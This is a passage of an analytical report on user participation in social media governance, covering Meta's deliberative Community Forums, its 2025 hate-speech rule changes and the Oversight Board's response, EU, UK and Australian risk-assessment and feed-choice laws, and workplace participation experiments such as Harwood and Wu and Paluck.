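Most of the forums use deliberative polling, a method that James Fishkin of Stanford University developed in the late 1980s. An ordinary survey often asks people about things they have never considered. A deliberative poll tries to find out what they would think if they had time to learn about the subject. Democracy Technologies, a publication that observed Meta's 2023 forum, describes the usual steps:

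1. Researchers draw a random sample of a population and survey its members.
2. The participants receive balanced background material, which ran to 50 pages in 2023.
3. They discuss the proposals in groups of about ten.
4. The groups choose questions for a panel of experts, who answer them in front of everyone.
5. The participants take the survey again.

A control group answers both surveys but doesn't read the material or meet. It shows how much opinions change for other reasons, such as a news story. If support for a proposal rises by 12 points among participants and by 2 points in the control group, the discussions probably account for about 10 of the 12 points.

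Groups at Meta's forums meet by video, with software instead of a human moderator. The software manages the queue of speakers, limits each turn to 45 seconds and prompts people who have not spoken. An observer saw groups sit in silence because speakers didn't realise they could end a turn early. Forty-five seconds is also very little time for someone to explain how harassment affected them.

### The forum on bullying in virtual reality

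Writing for Meta, Harris (2022) announced the first large forum in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums*. Participants would make non-binding recommendations about private spaces in virtual reality, such as members-only "worlds" on Meta's Horizon Worlds. Meta promised to publish the results, respond to them and explain any actions it would take.

The forum took place in December 2022, with more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries speaking 23 languages. They considered 56 proposals. Stanford CDDRL's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* reports how support changed for several of them. All but the first concern members-only spaces with repeated bullying or harassment:

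| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give platform owners access to video from members-only spaces | 59% | 71% |
| Warn users when they enter | 76% | 85% |
| Make the creator take a course on moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Make the space less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Stop the creator from earning money from it | 49% | 54% |
| Stop the creator from inviting more people | 43% | 49% |
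| Ban the creator from making more such spaces | 38% | 45% |
| Remove the space | 39% | 43% |

Support for every proposal in the table rose after the discussions, so participants wanted the platform to intervene more, though most still opposed the harshest penalties. These figures are the changes among participants, without subtracting any change in the control group.

The 71% majority for video access does not show how a particular group would weigh privacy against protection. Meta suggested that people might use members-only worlds for support groups. Members of a group for trans teenagers, for example, might value the space because nobody outside can watch, but they might also want protection from a bully inside the group.

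At the end of the weekend, 79% of participants were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. This is encouraging, but they answered before Meta had done anything, and the figure doesn't cover users who were not there.

### What Meta did with the results

Stanford published the forum's results in June 2023. On the same day, Clegg (2023) wrote for Meta in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* that the forum had provided valuable insights and proved that the method could work globally. He did not name any action that would follow.

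Meta had already expanded its test of members-only worlds in May. In the announcement, Meta (2023) credited user feedback, outside experts and an earlier, smaller test, but not the forum. It left most of the moderation to each world's creators. Meta also adopted a rule that resembles one of the forum's proposals. According to Meta's *What happens when you report someone in a members-only world in Worlds*, a visible world becomes hidden if a report is unresolved for 14 days. If the delay continues, Meta can stop new members from joining and eventually unpublish the world, which is harsher than most participants wanted. However, the penalty is for ignoring reports, and there is no clear evidence that the forum inspired it.

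Meta does credit the forum with a direct role in one feature, "mute assist", which uses automatic speech detection in public worlds. The table lists all the forums held by the end of 2025, using the participant numbers published by Meta:

| Forum | Countries | Participants | Changes Meta has linked to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation, 2022 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 | None named when Harris described it |
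| Bullying in virtual reality, December 2022 | 32 countries | 6,488 | Mute assist |
| AI chatbots, October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | User notifications, chatbot memory, a more neutral default |
| AI agents, October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | None named when the results came out |
| AI agents, with other companies, November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | None named in Meta's summary |

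Neither Meta nor Stanford appears to have published what a forum costs.

The 2023 forum has the longest list of effects. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that participants overwhelmingly accepted chatbots that use past conversations, as long as users know about it. It also reports that participants raised the needs of vulnerable users, and that the forum helped a team decide to give chatbots a more neutral manner by default. The participants may well have influenced these decisions, but the evidence is Meta's own account, and the company might have made the same choices anyway, since a chatbot that remembers its users is also good for business. A plan that Meta wanted but dropped because of a forum would be better evidence of influence, but its accounts of the 2022 and 2023 forums do not mention one.

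Meta also kept control of the agenda. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta's staff and the Stanford team chose the topics in 2023, and that Meta had not agreed in advance how it would respond. Some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them. After the 2024 forum, Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* announced that Meta would disclose more about how it uses the results, and that Stanford would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them what had happened. Both changes are improvements, but the forums still count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

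The newest series has a wider range of sponsors. In Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, the organisers say more companies would join a forum planned for 2026. If several companies receive the same recommendations, outsiders could at least compare what each does with them.

### Why a representative sample can miss the people most affected

If a marginalised community makes up 1% of a platform's users, a random sample of 100 users will contain one member on average, and there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that it will contain none.

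A larger sample solves only part of the problem. If a community makes up 1% of the population, 1,545 participants would include about 15 of its members, spread over four countries. About 10% of ten-person discussion groups would have at least one member (1 − 0.99^10), and the rest would discuss the community without anyone from it. About 0.4% of groups would have two or more. The 2023 forum had 166 groups, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, so on average fewer than one group would have had two or more members who could support or contradict each other.

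The community would hardly affect the final figures either. If 70% of everyone else supports a proposal and the whole community opposes it, overall support is 0.99 × 70% = 69.3%. That is only 0.7 points lower, while the margin of error for a simple random sample of 1,545 is more than 2 points. The average in an A/B test hides a small group's losses in the same way.

The sample also depends on which population the researchers choose. For the forum on bullying, they recruited a cross-section of social media users, many of whom had probably never used virtual reality. That population excluded people who had left social media because of harassment.

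### Giving an affected minority more weight

One remedy is oversampling, which means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population would give. If 200 of a forum's 1,200 participants belonged to the 1% community, about five in six discussion groups of ten would include at least one member. The margin of error for the community's own opinion would be about 7 percentage points, compared with about 25 if only 15 members took part. When calculating overall support, researchers could give each of the 200 about one twentieth the weight of any other participant, which would bring the community's share back to 1%.

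Oversampling can therefore keep equal representation in the result. But it gives the community more than its share of speaking time, and a platform would have to ask people about their sexuality, race or disability to recruit the community's members. Some people would not want Meta to have that information, so an outside organisation could do the recruiting and give Meta only the group totals.

A platform could also hold separate discussions for the community, as Vaccaro and colleagues did in their moderation workshops. Members could compare experiences and find out where they disagree before meeting everyone else. But if the groups never meet, other users will not hear from community members, and the forum loses one of its strengths. In the virtual reality forum, 75% of participants said they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves.

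A veto on certain questions would go much further, because it would let 1% of users block something the other 99% want. The objection is that a random sample is fair because everyone has the same chance of selection and every answer counts equally. A veto also requires someone to decide who belongs to the group and who speaks for it. On Mastodon, a veto for each side of the dispute over quote posts could have blocked every design.

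Supporters of a veto could reply that a rule affects some people more than others. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* bases deliberative democracy on the idea that people affected by a policy should have a part in it. If that is the reason for including people, someone who may receive death threats because of a rule has a stronger claim than someone who will never notice it. Constitutions also protect some rights from a simple majority.

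A limited veto seems easier to defend than a general one. It could apply only to rules about how others may treat the group, and delay a change for, say, three months while the company publishes a reply to the objections. Going by Meta's published description, its forums don't appear to have used any such veto. Meta promises a representative sample in each country and mentions help with internet access and childcare, which should make the sample less biased towards people with money and free time.

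### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta announced the changes on 7 January 2025. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its moderation, quotes the new hate-speech rules in its decision *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025). An archived news report, News Sniffer's *Meta ‘hastily’ changed moderation policy with little regard to impact*, mentions the change in how Meta recommends political posts.

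| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that a protected group does not or should not exist | Meta banned them as one of the most severe violations. | It deleted the rule. |
| Claims that people are mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation | The ban on insults covered them. | It allowed them. |
| Calls to exclude people by sex or gender | The public rules allowed them only for health and support groups. | The public rules also allowed them for bathrooms, sports and specific schools. |
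| Fact-checking in the United States | Outside organisations checked posts. | Users write Community Notes, which appear when people who usually disagree both find them helpful. |
| Political posts | Instagram had planned to recommend fewer. | Meta decided to recommend more. |

The rule on exclusion changed less than it seems. Meta's unpublished guidance already allowed calls for exclusion from sports and, after a special review, from bathrooms. The new rules made these exceptions public, so users can at least see what moderators will allow.

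Meta also reduced its use of software to look for less serious violations, so it now relies more on users to report them. It explained, as quoted by Contrary Research, that "too much harmless content gets censored" and that many people lose access to their accounts by mistake. The moderation workshops support this complaint, because LGBTQ+ people, artists and activists described the same errors. In one Oversight Board case, Meta had removed a drag artist's video over a slur the artist was using about themselves, which the rules allowed. But Meta could have cut back its software to reduce these mistakes without also changing its rules to let users call gay people mentally ill.

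The Express Tribune's *Meta policy fuels hate speech, survey finds* notes that the decision was widely seen as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The changes had mixed effects on marginalised users. If Instagram recommends more political posts, activists like those Luther and colleagues interviewed could gain an audience, but they could also attract more hostile strangers.

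### The Oversight Board's response

Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'* reports that Meta did not consult the Oversight Board before announcing its January 2025 changes. The Board first commented on them on 23 April 2025, when it published decisions in 11 cases. It wrote in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", without publishing what it had done beforehand to assess their effect on human rights.

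The Board made 17 recommendations. It asked Meta to assess how the new rules could harm LGBTQ+ people, immigrants and people in the Global Majority (roughly, Africa, Asia and Latin America), and to report on this every six months. It also called on Meta to engage with the people affected, as the United Nations' principles for business require. Those principles are voluntary, unlike the European duties that also apply to Meta.

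The Board did not always side with Meta's critics. In the gender identity case, a majority agreed with Meta that two videos criticising a trans woman and a trans girl could stay online, because they concerned a matter of public debate. A minority thought both videos broke the old rules, but the whole Board agreed that neither broke the new ones.

The case also showed a weakness in relying on user reports. Nine people reported the video of the trans woman, whom another woman had confronted in a university bathroom. Meta told the Board that the post's description of her as male would have broken its bullying rules, but only if she had reported it herself. The Board suggested letting people name trusted accounts that could report for them. Meta replied that this would be technically difficult and that people might abuse it, but agreed to explore the idea.

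In its June 2025 answer, *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), Meta said that it had assessed the risks before 7 January and had considered its other policies and users' ability to report posts. This is consistent with the Board's complaint that nothing was public. An internal assessment is not participation, and the answer does not say that Meta spoke to any of the people at risk.

Meta considers a topic suitable for a community forum if it is significant, involves difficult trade-offs and affects a whole category of rules instead of a single product. Changes to hate-speech rules meet all three conditions, so Meta's own criteria would have justified a forum. A representative sample might have approved some of the changes, since Americans were sharply divided over trans rights. Even then, Meta could have learned which parts worried the people affected and whether they would post less as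 a result.

### What users and campaigners reported afterwards

In 2025, the women's rights campaign group UltraViolet and the LGBTQ+ campaign groups All Out and GLAAD surveyed users. According to UltraViolet, the survey reached 7,000 people in 86 countries, mostly women and LGBTQ+ people. Of these, 72% saw more hate against protected groups, 92% felt less protected from harmful content, and over a quarter said someone had targeted them directly. GLAAD also reports more self-censorship, which would count as resistance or withdrawal if it means people post less.

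These figures cannot show how common such experiences are among all users. The survey was part of a campaign called Make Meta Safe, and people who had noticed more hate had more reason to answer. Respondents also had to compare the present with their memory of the past. Even the reported number of respondents varies, and the cover of the full report, *More Hate, Fewer Protections* (Sherman, Toledo and Garfield, 2025), gives it as "over 5,000". Unlike a Community Forum, the survey reached many of the people most affected but did not select them at random.

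Meta publishes its own figures on harmful posts, but UltraViolet (2025) objects that Meta has narrowed its definition of harm. The objection is sound because 1,000 posts calling gay people mentally ill could all count as violations under the old rules and none under the new ones, although gay users see the same posts.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, avoided this problem by applying its own definition of abuse to nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at members of the US Congress. ASIS International reports that abusive comments rose from 24,000 in the six months before January 2025 to 78,000 in the six months after. But a new president and Congress also took office that month, and angrier politics could explain part of the increase. Abuse of members of Congress is also a poor measure of the abuse that ordinary trans users receive.

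Surveying a random sample of LGBTQ+ users before and after the change would have given much better evidence. Meta could also have reduced its use of detection software in some countries first and compared them with similar countries where nothing had changed.

### The position in 2026

Meta's new hate-speech rules remain in force despite protest, whereas protest forced Instagram to withdraw part of its feed update in 2022. In April 2025 the Oversight Board asked Meta for a small change, to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy, because many people see the word as presenting trans identity as an ideology. The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board's warning* reports that in March 2026 Meta was still "assessing feasibility". Meta is bound by the Board's decisions on individual posts, but not by its policy recommendations.

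GLAAD lowered its safety scores for all of Meta's platforms in 2026, giving Instagram 41, Facebook 40 and Threads 39. GLAAD sets the criteria and campaigns against the rules, so the scores are better read as its judgement than as a measurement of abuse.

Meta consulted the Oversight Board before expanding Community Notes to other countries. In November 2025 it asked which features of a country, such as limits on press freedom, should lead it to keep the programme out. The Board's *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*, published in March 2026, found that notes could improve online discussion but could be dangerous under repressive governments and around some elections. Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO* that it would carry out the main recommendation in part and update the Board on its criteria as it expands. The consultation came early enough to affect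 where Meta introduces the notes. But Meta asked only which countries to leave out, not whether to expand, and it consulted a board of 21 experts rather than the people the expansion would affect.

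## Laws on assessing major changes in advance and on switching ranking off

Meta kept its assessment of the January 2025 rule changes internal, so outsiders could not check it. The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom now requires platforms to assess certain updates before release. In November 2026 Australia passed a law that also lets each user switch recommendations off. Both approaches could help marginalised communities, but neither gives them the right to take part in the decision.

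### The European Union's duty to assess risks first

The strictest rules in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services include Meta's platforms. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, added Reddit and Roblox in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Mastodon has far too few users for the rules to apply.

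Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year and before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include harm to freedom of expression and to the right not to suffer discrimination, so they could include a minority losing its audience after an update. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

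Whether a change must be assessed in advance depends on whether it counts as a functionality with a critical impact. A new tab for recommended videos would be a functionality, but it is less clear whether the term covers a change in how strongly the ranking favours video, or the deletion of a hate-speech rule. The platform makes this judgement first, and its auditors review it later. The list of risks runs from election integrity to public health, and *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* observes that it could cover a huge range of policy issues. An assessment could easily give a small community's lost reach only a paragraph, or leave it out.

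The advice on involving people is in a different part of the Act, Recital 90, which Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 90* reproduces. Platforms should test their assumptions with the groups most affected by the risks and by the measures taken to reduce those risks. "Where appropriate", they should involve representatives of users and of affected groups through surveys, focus groups, round tables and "other consultation and design methods", a phrase broad enough to include co-design. But a recital only explains the aims of an EU law and helps courts to interpret it. It doesn't create a duty of its own. Even a platform that followed Recital 90 fully would keep the final decision, so this would count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

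The EU's audit rules give the recital some force. An independent auditor examines each of these platforms every year and, under the rules published by EUR-Lex, must look at "whether and how" the platform tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor must also check whether the platform correctly identified which functionalities needed an assessment before release. A platform that consulted nobody would not fail automatically, but it would have to explain this to the auditor.

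### The United Kingdom's duty to assess significant changes

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers a broader range of changes. Section 9 requires a new risk assessment before "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". It applies to services of any size where users can encounter each other's posts.

The regulator, Ofcom, explains in its *Risk Assessment Guidance and Risk Profiles* (2026) that a change is likely to be significant if it materially affects a vulnerable group or a large share of users. Examples include a new recommender system, a new goal for an existing one (such as longer viewing time) and a change in what the platform allows people to post. Even a fairly minor change can be significant on a large service. Instagram's move to recommended video in 2022 would almost certainly have qualified.

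However, the assessment covers only the risk of illegal content and of people using the service to commit crimes, with a separate assessment for harm to children. Tumblr's 2018 ban on erotic content would have needed an assessment under today's rules, because Ofcom gives a decision to allow or prohibit adult content as an example of a significant change. But the ban probably reduced the risk of illegal content, so Tumblr could have done the assessment properly and gone ahead without considering what its trans users would lose.

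Ofcom divides the evidence for an assessment into core inputs, which every service should use, and enhanced inputs, which large or risky services should also consider. User complaints are a core input. Consulting users and contacting groups that represent them are two of the eight enhanced inputs. Ofcom expects services with more than seven million UK users to use more than the core inputs, but says that the type and number of extra inputs is "down to you". A platform could choose A/B tests, moderation records and an external audit without consulting anyone the change affects. Ofcom does call contact with representative groups "particularly beneficial" before a significant change.

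The main provisions differ in how far they bind a platform:

| Text | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 34 | Yes | Assessing risks every year and before releasing critical functionalities |
| EU, Article 42 | Yes | Publishing the results, with information about consultations "where applicable" |
| EU audit rules, Article 13 | Yes, for auditors | Checking whether and how the platform tested its assumptions with affected groups |
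| EU, Recital 90 | No | Involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate |
| UK, section 9 | Yes | Assessing the risk of illegal content before any significant change |
| Ofcom's guidance | No | Consulting users and representative groups as one way to gather evidence |

In the UK, a service that fails to make a proper assessment risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. It cannot be fined just for choosing a different kind of evidence, as long as that evidence is good enough for an accurate assessment.

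### What the published assessments disclose

The Commission named the first very large platforms in April 2023. According to the DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* (2024), the public could expect their first risk assessment and audit reports by the end of November 2024, 19 months later. Platforms publish the reports after the audit, so by the time a community can read what a platform assumed about it, the update may be a year old. Platforms may also remove confidential information from the public version.

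As the first reports came due, civil society groups asked each platform, in CDT's *Joint Statement Transparency DSA* (2024), to state in its report whether it had held consultations specifically for the assessment, how large these were and who took part. They wanted platforms that talk to outside groups all year to explain exactly how this changed the assessment and how they told those groups what had happened as a result. They also asked how platforms planned to improve their assessments of new functionalities.

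These requests are sensible because the legal duty to publish information about consultations does not specify how much detail is enough. Suppose the video app in the Arnstein's ladder example had to publish an assessment of its plan to rank sign-language videos lower. Deaf users would learn almost nothing from "We regularly engage with disability organisations". A useful entry would state how many deaf creators the company consulted, whether it consulted them before or after building the prototype, what they asked for and which requests it refused. The EU's template for audit reports already has a similar section for each outside party the auditors consulted, where they record the dates and what that party told them. Platforms must also publish a response to their auditors' recommendations, but they don't have to publish one to the communities they consult.

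The reports have remained hard to use in later rounds. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call them legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their publication built a searchable library with an AI tool to help people find relevant passages. Specialist groups can go through the reports by hand. Liberties and EPD's *DSA Risk Assessment* covers those published in late 2025 for seven services, including Instagram, TikTok and X. A small organisation of sex workers or trans users would struggle to do the same every year.

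The assessments may also have little effect. On 3 December 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had not properly assessed the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that this risk stayed largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports, even where the company had identified it. Meta can still contest the finding. But if a company can report the same risk, involving millions of advertisements, for four years, a community with a few thousand members has little reason to expect a quick response.

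### Enforcement has not focused on consultation

The duty to assess a feature before release has had one clear success. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite, which rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission was worried about addiction, especially among children, and the case did not depend on whether TikTok had consulted anyone.

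In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) identifies children's safety and addictive design as the main themes of enforcement that year. The online marketplace Temu received a €200 million fine over illegal goods. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu must now redo its risk analysis and examine whether its recommender systems help spread such goods. The Commission can therefore force a company to redo an assessment, including the part about ranking.

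In the Meta case, the Commission suggested that the company use "the best available evidence and scientific information" on scammers' tactics, wording that closely follows the opening of Recital 90. The recital also recommends testing assumptions with the people most affected, but the Commission's suggested measures do not mention asking people who have lost money to scams. No platform appears to have been fined for failing to consult an affected group. Because the advice is in a recital, the Commission would probably have to argue that the failure to consult made the assessment inadequate.

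### Australia's choice of feed

Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, less than three months after the government published a draft. According to the official summary in the Prime Minister's *My feed, My Way*, social media platforms will have to notify all new and existing users and let them choose a default feed, either one with personalised recommendations or one that shows only posts from accounts they follow.

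According to Information Age's *Digital duty of care to let Aussies opt out of social media*, the government avoided calling this opt-in or opt-out because a pop-up message would present both options. The pop-up matters because most people never look for such a setting.

Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that platforms must also write a risk assessment every year and identify major design changes that create new harms. Stan (2026) adds in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech* that users gain a right to sue and that fines can reach 5% of a company's global revenue. The right to sue gives individuals a power they lack in most consultations, but they can use it only after the harm has happened.

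Australia's risk assessments may have the same weakness for marginalised creators as the UK's. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, argued that the September draft's idea of a safe online environment was too narrow to cover fundamental rights such as freedom of expression, which the EU's Act covers. Some details of the feed choice also depend on the government. Mallesons' *Digital duty of care*, a law firm's reading of the draft, suggested that the minister could end up shaping the initiative. Under the draft itself, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), some of the main schedules would start only 12 months after royal assent. If Parliament kept that delay, platforms have until late 2027 to comply with those schedules.

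### The campaign and Instagram's objections

The feed choice followed a campaign by Teach Us Consent, a group founded by Chanel Contos. In December 2025 the group published an open letter asking the Australian government to make recommendations opt-in. More than 15,000 people supported the letter, including members of parliament and advocates for gender equality. The group was worried about misogynistic content that people had not asked to see, and it considers the new law consistent with its aims.

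Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that the group is now campaigning for a similar rule in the UK. The group commissioned a survey of 1,966 UK adults, in which 88.5% were worried about algorithms recommending content hostile to women and girls. This shows that the concern is widespread, but not that people want to switch recommendations off. The UK government responded that it was introducing a social media ban for under-16s, which would not help adult women.

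Instagram's Adam Mosseri objected to the Australian plan in September, saying that Instagram would be much less interesting without ranking and that creators who depend on it to reach an audience would suffer (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*). The law does not eliminate ranking, since anyone can keep it. Annika Wells, the communications minister, made this point in a speech and argued that platforms have designed their feeds to hold people's attention, whether or not this is good for them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia's proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*).

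Mosseri's point about creators is harder to dismiss. Suppose that 20% of all users choose the feed without recommendations. Suppose also that the ranked feed shows a post to 30% of its author's followers, and the other feed to 50%. The table gives the views per post for three imaginary creators:

| Creator | Followers | Views from strangers before | Total before | Total after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
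| Protest organiser | 10,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 3,400 | +13% |
| Photographer | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0% |
| New artist | 500 | 2,000 | 2,150 | 1,770 | −18% |

The photographer gets 2,400 views from the 8,000 followers who use the ranked feed, 1,000 from the 2,000 who use the feed without recommendations, and 1,600 from strangers, down from 2,000. The real percentages could be very different, but as long as the feed without recommendations shows followers more of what they follow, it should help people with an established community and hurt people who are still looking for one. Mosseri spoke up for creators still looking for a community, while many of Instagram's critics in 2022 already had one.

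A chronological feed also favours people who post often. A shop that posts ten times a day would appear 70 times a week in its followers' feeds, while an activist who posts weekly would appear once. An activist with a job or a disability may be unable to post as often as the shop.

### Controls that platforms already offer

Users in the EU also have some control over their feeds. Under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, which means using data about a person to predict their interests. This version does not have to be limited to accounts the person follows. It could show whatever is most popular, which would not help a small community.

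*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reviews the finer controls. Since October 2026, Facebook has let people describe in their own words what they want to see. Instagram offers topic settings, and TikTok offers both topic settings and keyword filters. These controls are more useful than a single switch for someone who wants recommendations without, say, videos about weight loss. But Facebook combines the instructions with its other signals, and TikTok states that its topic settings do not remove a subject entirely. Trattner wants platforms to honour a request to pause a topic for a stated period, even if the person reads one article about it during that time. He also notes that controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.

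In the UK, the largest services will have to assess the tools they give adults for limiting certain kinds of content. Ofcom's *Draft user empowerment assessment guidance* advises them to use more than one enhanced input for these assessments, and consulting affected users would again be one option.

### Where individual choice is enough

Individual choice has advantages over a workshop or forum. It reaches millions of people, does not require anyone to reveal their sexuality or disability to a company, and works for someone who disagrees with everyone else in their community. For an interface update, a lasting choice can solve most of the problem.

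Ranking, like quoting on Mastodon, involves other people, so a person cannot fully control its effects on them through their own settings. Suppose an update cut the protest organiser's reach among 10,000 followers from 50% to 30%, a loss of 2,000 views per post. If 20% of the followers then switched ranking off, the organiser would regain 400 of those views. Switching it off in the organiser's own feed would regain none. To recover the rest, the organiser would have to persuade the other 8,000 followers to switch ranking off too, or the platform to change the ranking.

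The same limit applies to abuse. A trans woman who switches recommendations off may see fewer hostile posts, but the platform can still recommend her posts to hostile strangers. She could make her account private, but she would also lose the strangers who might have become friends or customers. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026), a researcher says the Australian plan gives people control over only one component of a much larger system. Harmful experiences also come from other users' choices, which people can't change through settings on their own feeds.

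If many users switched ranking off, the platform would lose viewing time and advertising revenue, which could put pressure on it. A marginalised community is too small to exert that pressure alone. The platform would also learn only that people were dissatisfied, not why, and could respond by making the recommendations more entertaining.

Each approach could make up for some of what the other lacks. Before Australian platforms introduce the new feed, they could ask creators from marginalised communities how it should order posts, how to describe the two options, and which changes in reach to monitor. Regulators could ask platforms to publish how many people choose each feed and how this affects small and large accounts. The women who campaigned for the Australian law had to organise to win each user a choice of feed, and creators who want a say over other people's feeds will probably have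 to organise too.

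## Experiments on whether having a say reduces resistance

Companies would have more reason to give creators a say in an update if doing so made people less likely to resist it. Cases such as Wikipedia's votes can't show whether it does, but an experiment can test this by giving only some people a say and comparing what the two groups do. Researchers have run such experiments in factories, offices and online studies, but apparently never on a social media update. The two experiments that seem most relevant come from a researcher who later turned out to have fabricated data.

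### A change of work in a pyjama factory

In 1947 the Harwood company wanted to change how people worked at its pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. When it had moved workers to new tasks before, output had fallen and many had quit. Lester Coch, the personnel manager, and John French, a psychologist, introduced the change in three different ways and published the results in *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), which became one of the most cited papers in management. Desmond and Wilson (2018), in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change*, describe the groups:

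| Group | Workers | How the company introduced the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pressers | 18 | Managers announced the new job and the new pay per piece, then took questions. |
| Folders | 13 | Managers explained the change in more detail, and the workers chose representatives who helped to design the job and set the rate. |
| Two groups with full participation | 8 and 7 | Every worker helped to design the job and set the rate. |

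The pressers were hostile almost from the start. They held back output and filed complaints about the rate, and three of them (17%) quit within 40 days. *Participation and Social Engineering in Early Organizational Action Research* (Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen, 2017) quotes French's summary of the other results. Groups that participated more produced more, showed less aggression towards management and had fewer members quit. With full participation, output rose to about 15% above its level before the change.

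Coch and French then tried full participation with the pressers. The company had broken up their group after 32 days, but two and a half months later it brought 13 of them back together for another pressing job and let them all help plan it. This time they quickly reached the expected output. This is the study's most persuasive evidence, because the same people reacted differently when the company treated them differently. However, the angriest pressers had probably left by then, and the rest had seen the company break up a group that restricted its output.

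The comparison between groups is weaker. The pressers did a different job from the folders, and nothing suggests that the groups were chosen at random to have a say. According to Desmond and Wilson, the pressers already had a reputation for limiting themselves to 50 units a day and turning on a colleague who made more. The other groups, which had more say, also heard a more dramatic case for the change. Managers showed them two garments and told them that the one made in 1946 had sold for twice as much as the one made in 1947. A union official might have questioned this claim, since consumer prices overall rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947. And because members of a group influence each other, the study is closer to a comparison of four groups than of 46 people.

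### What the pressers were resisting

The factory's workers had recently voted to join the International Ladies' Garment Workers' Union, which was supposed to negotiate their piece rates. William Gomberg, a senior union official, wrote in 1966 that the union had not known about the experiment. Alfred Marrow, who owned Harwood, found this improbable but confirmed that the company had not announced the research. Gomberg attributed a walkout at the factory to growing tension after a dispute over rates, while Marrow called it a quarrel inside the union.

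Desmond and Wilson argue that what Coch and French called resistance was partly workers defending their pay. The participating groups could choose how to do the new job but could not reject the company's goal of higher output. Kristiansen and Bloch-Poulsen likewise conclude that the workers influenced the methods but not the goals. They add that workers may have shown less open aggression only because they suspected the researchers would report them to management, and that people may stay in a job because there are few others nearby.

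These objections matter for any platform that hopes to reduce resistance. If a company invited trans users to help word the announcement of a harmful rule and complaints then fell by half, this would be a success by Coch and French's standard, even though the rule would do just as much harm.

French and other colleagues later repeated the experiment at other Harwood plants and in Norway, with the unions fully informed. Desmond and Wilson report that these studies were less successful in confirming the original hypotheses and received much less attention.

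The folders are the group most like a platform's users, since most of them took part only through representatives. Coch and French found limited support for their idea that direct participation works better than representation, so the folders seem to have benefited too. But the folders had chosen their representatives from 13 colleagues they saw every day, whereas few users know the people on a platform's advisory council.

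### A larger experiment in a Chinese factory

Wu and Paluck (2022), in *Having a voice in your group*, avoided many of Harwood's problems. They randomly split all 65 sewing groups at a clothing factory in China between two conditions. The groups had 1,752 workers, nearly all women. In 31 groups, a research assistant led a 20-minute discussion once a week for six weeks, in which the workers talked about their work and set personal goals while the supervisor kept quiet. In the other 34 groups, the supervisor lectured as usual while an assistant took notes, so that both conditions had an observer.

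The workers' pay depended entirely on how much they produced. Those in the discussion groups earned 10.6% more than the others during the six weeks, with an uncertainty range of roughly 3% to 19%. The difference lasted nine weeks after the meetings stopped. In the 12 weeks after the meetings, 15% of the workers in the discussion groups quit, compared with 23% of the others. Wu and Paluck had not expected to receive the quitting figures, so they could not plan that analysis in advance as they had for output.

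In a factory, quitting is the closest equivalent to leaving a platform, and a gap of eight percentage points is large for two hours of discussion in total. The experiment suggests that people stay longer where they can regularly speak up. It did not test whether speaking up would make them accept an unwelcome change, because the company was not introducing any change.

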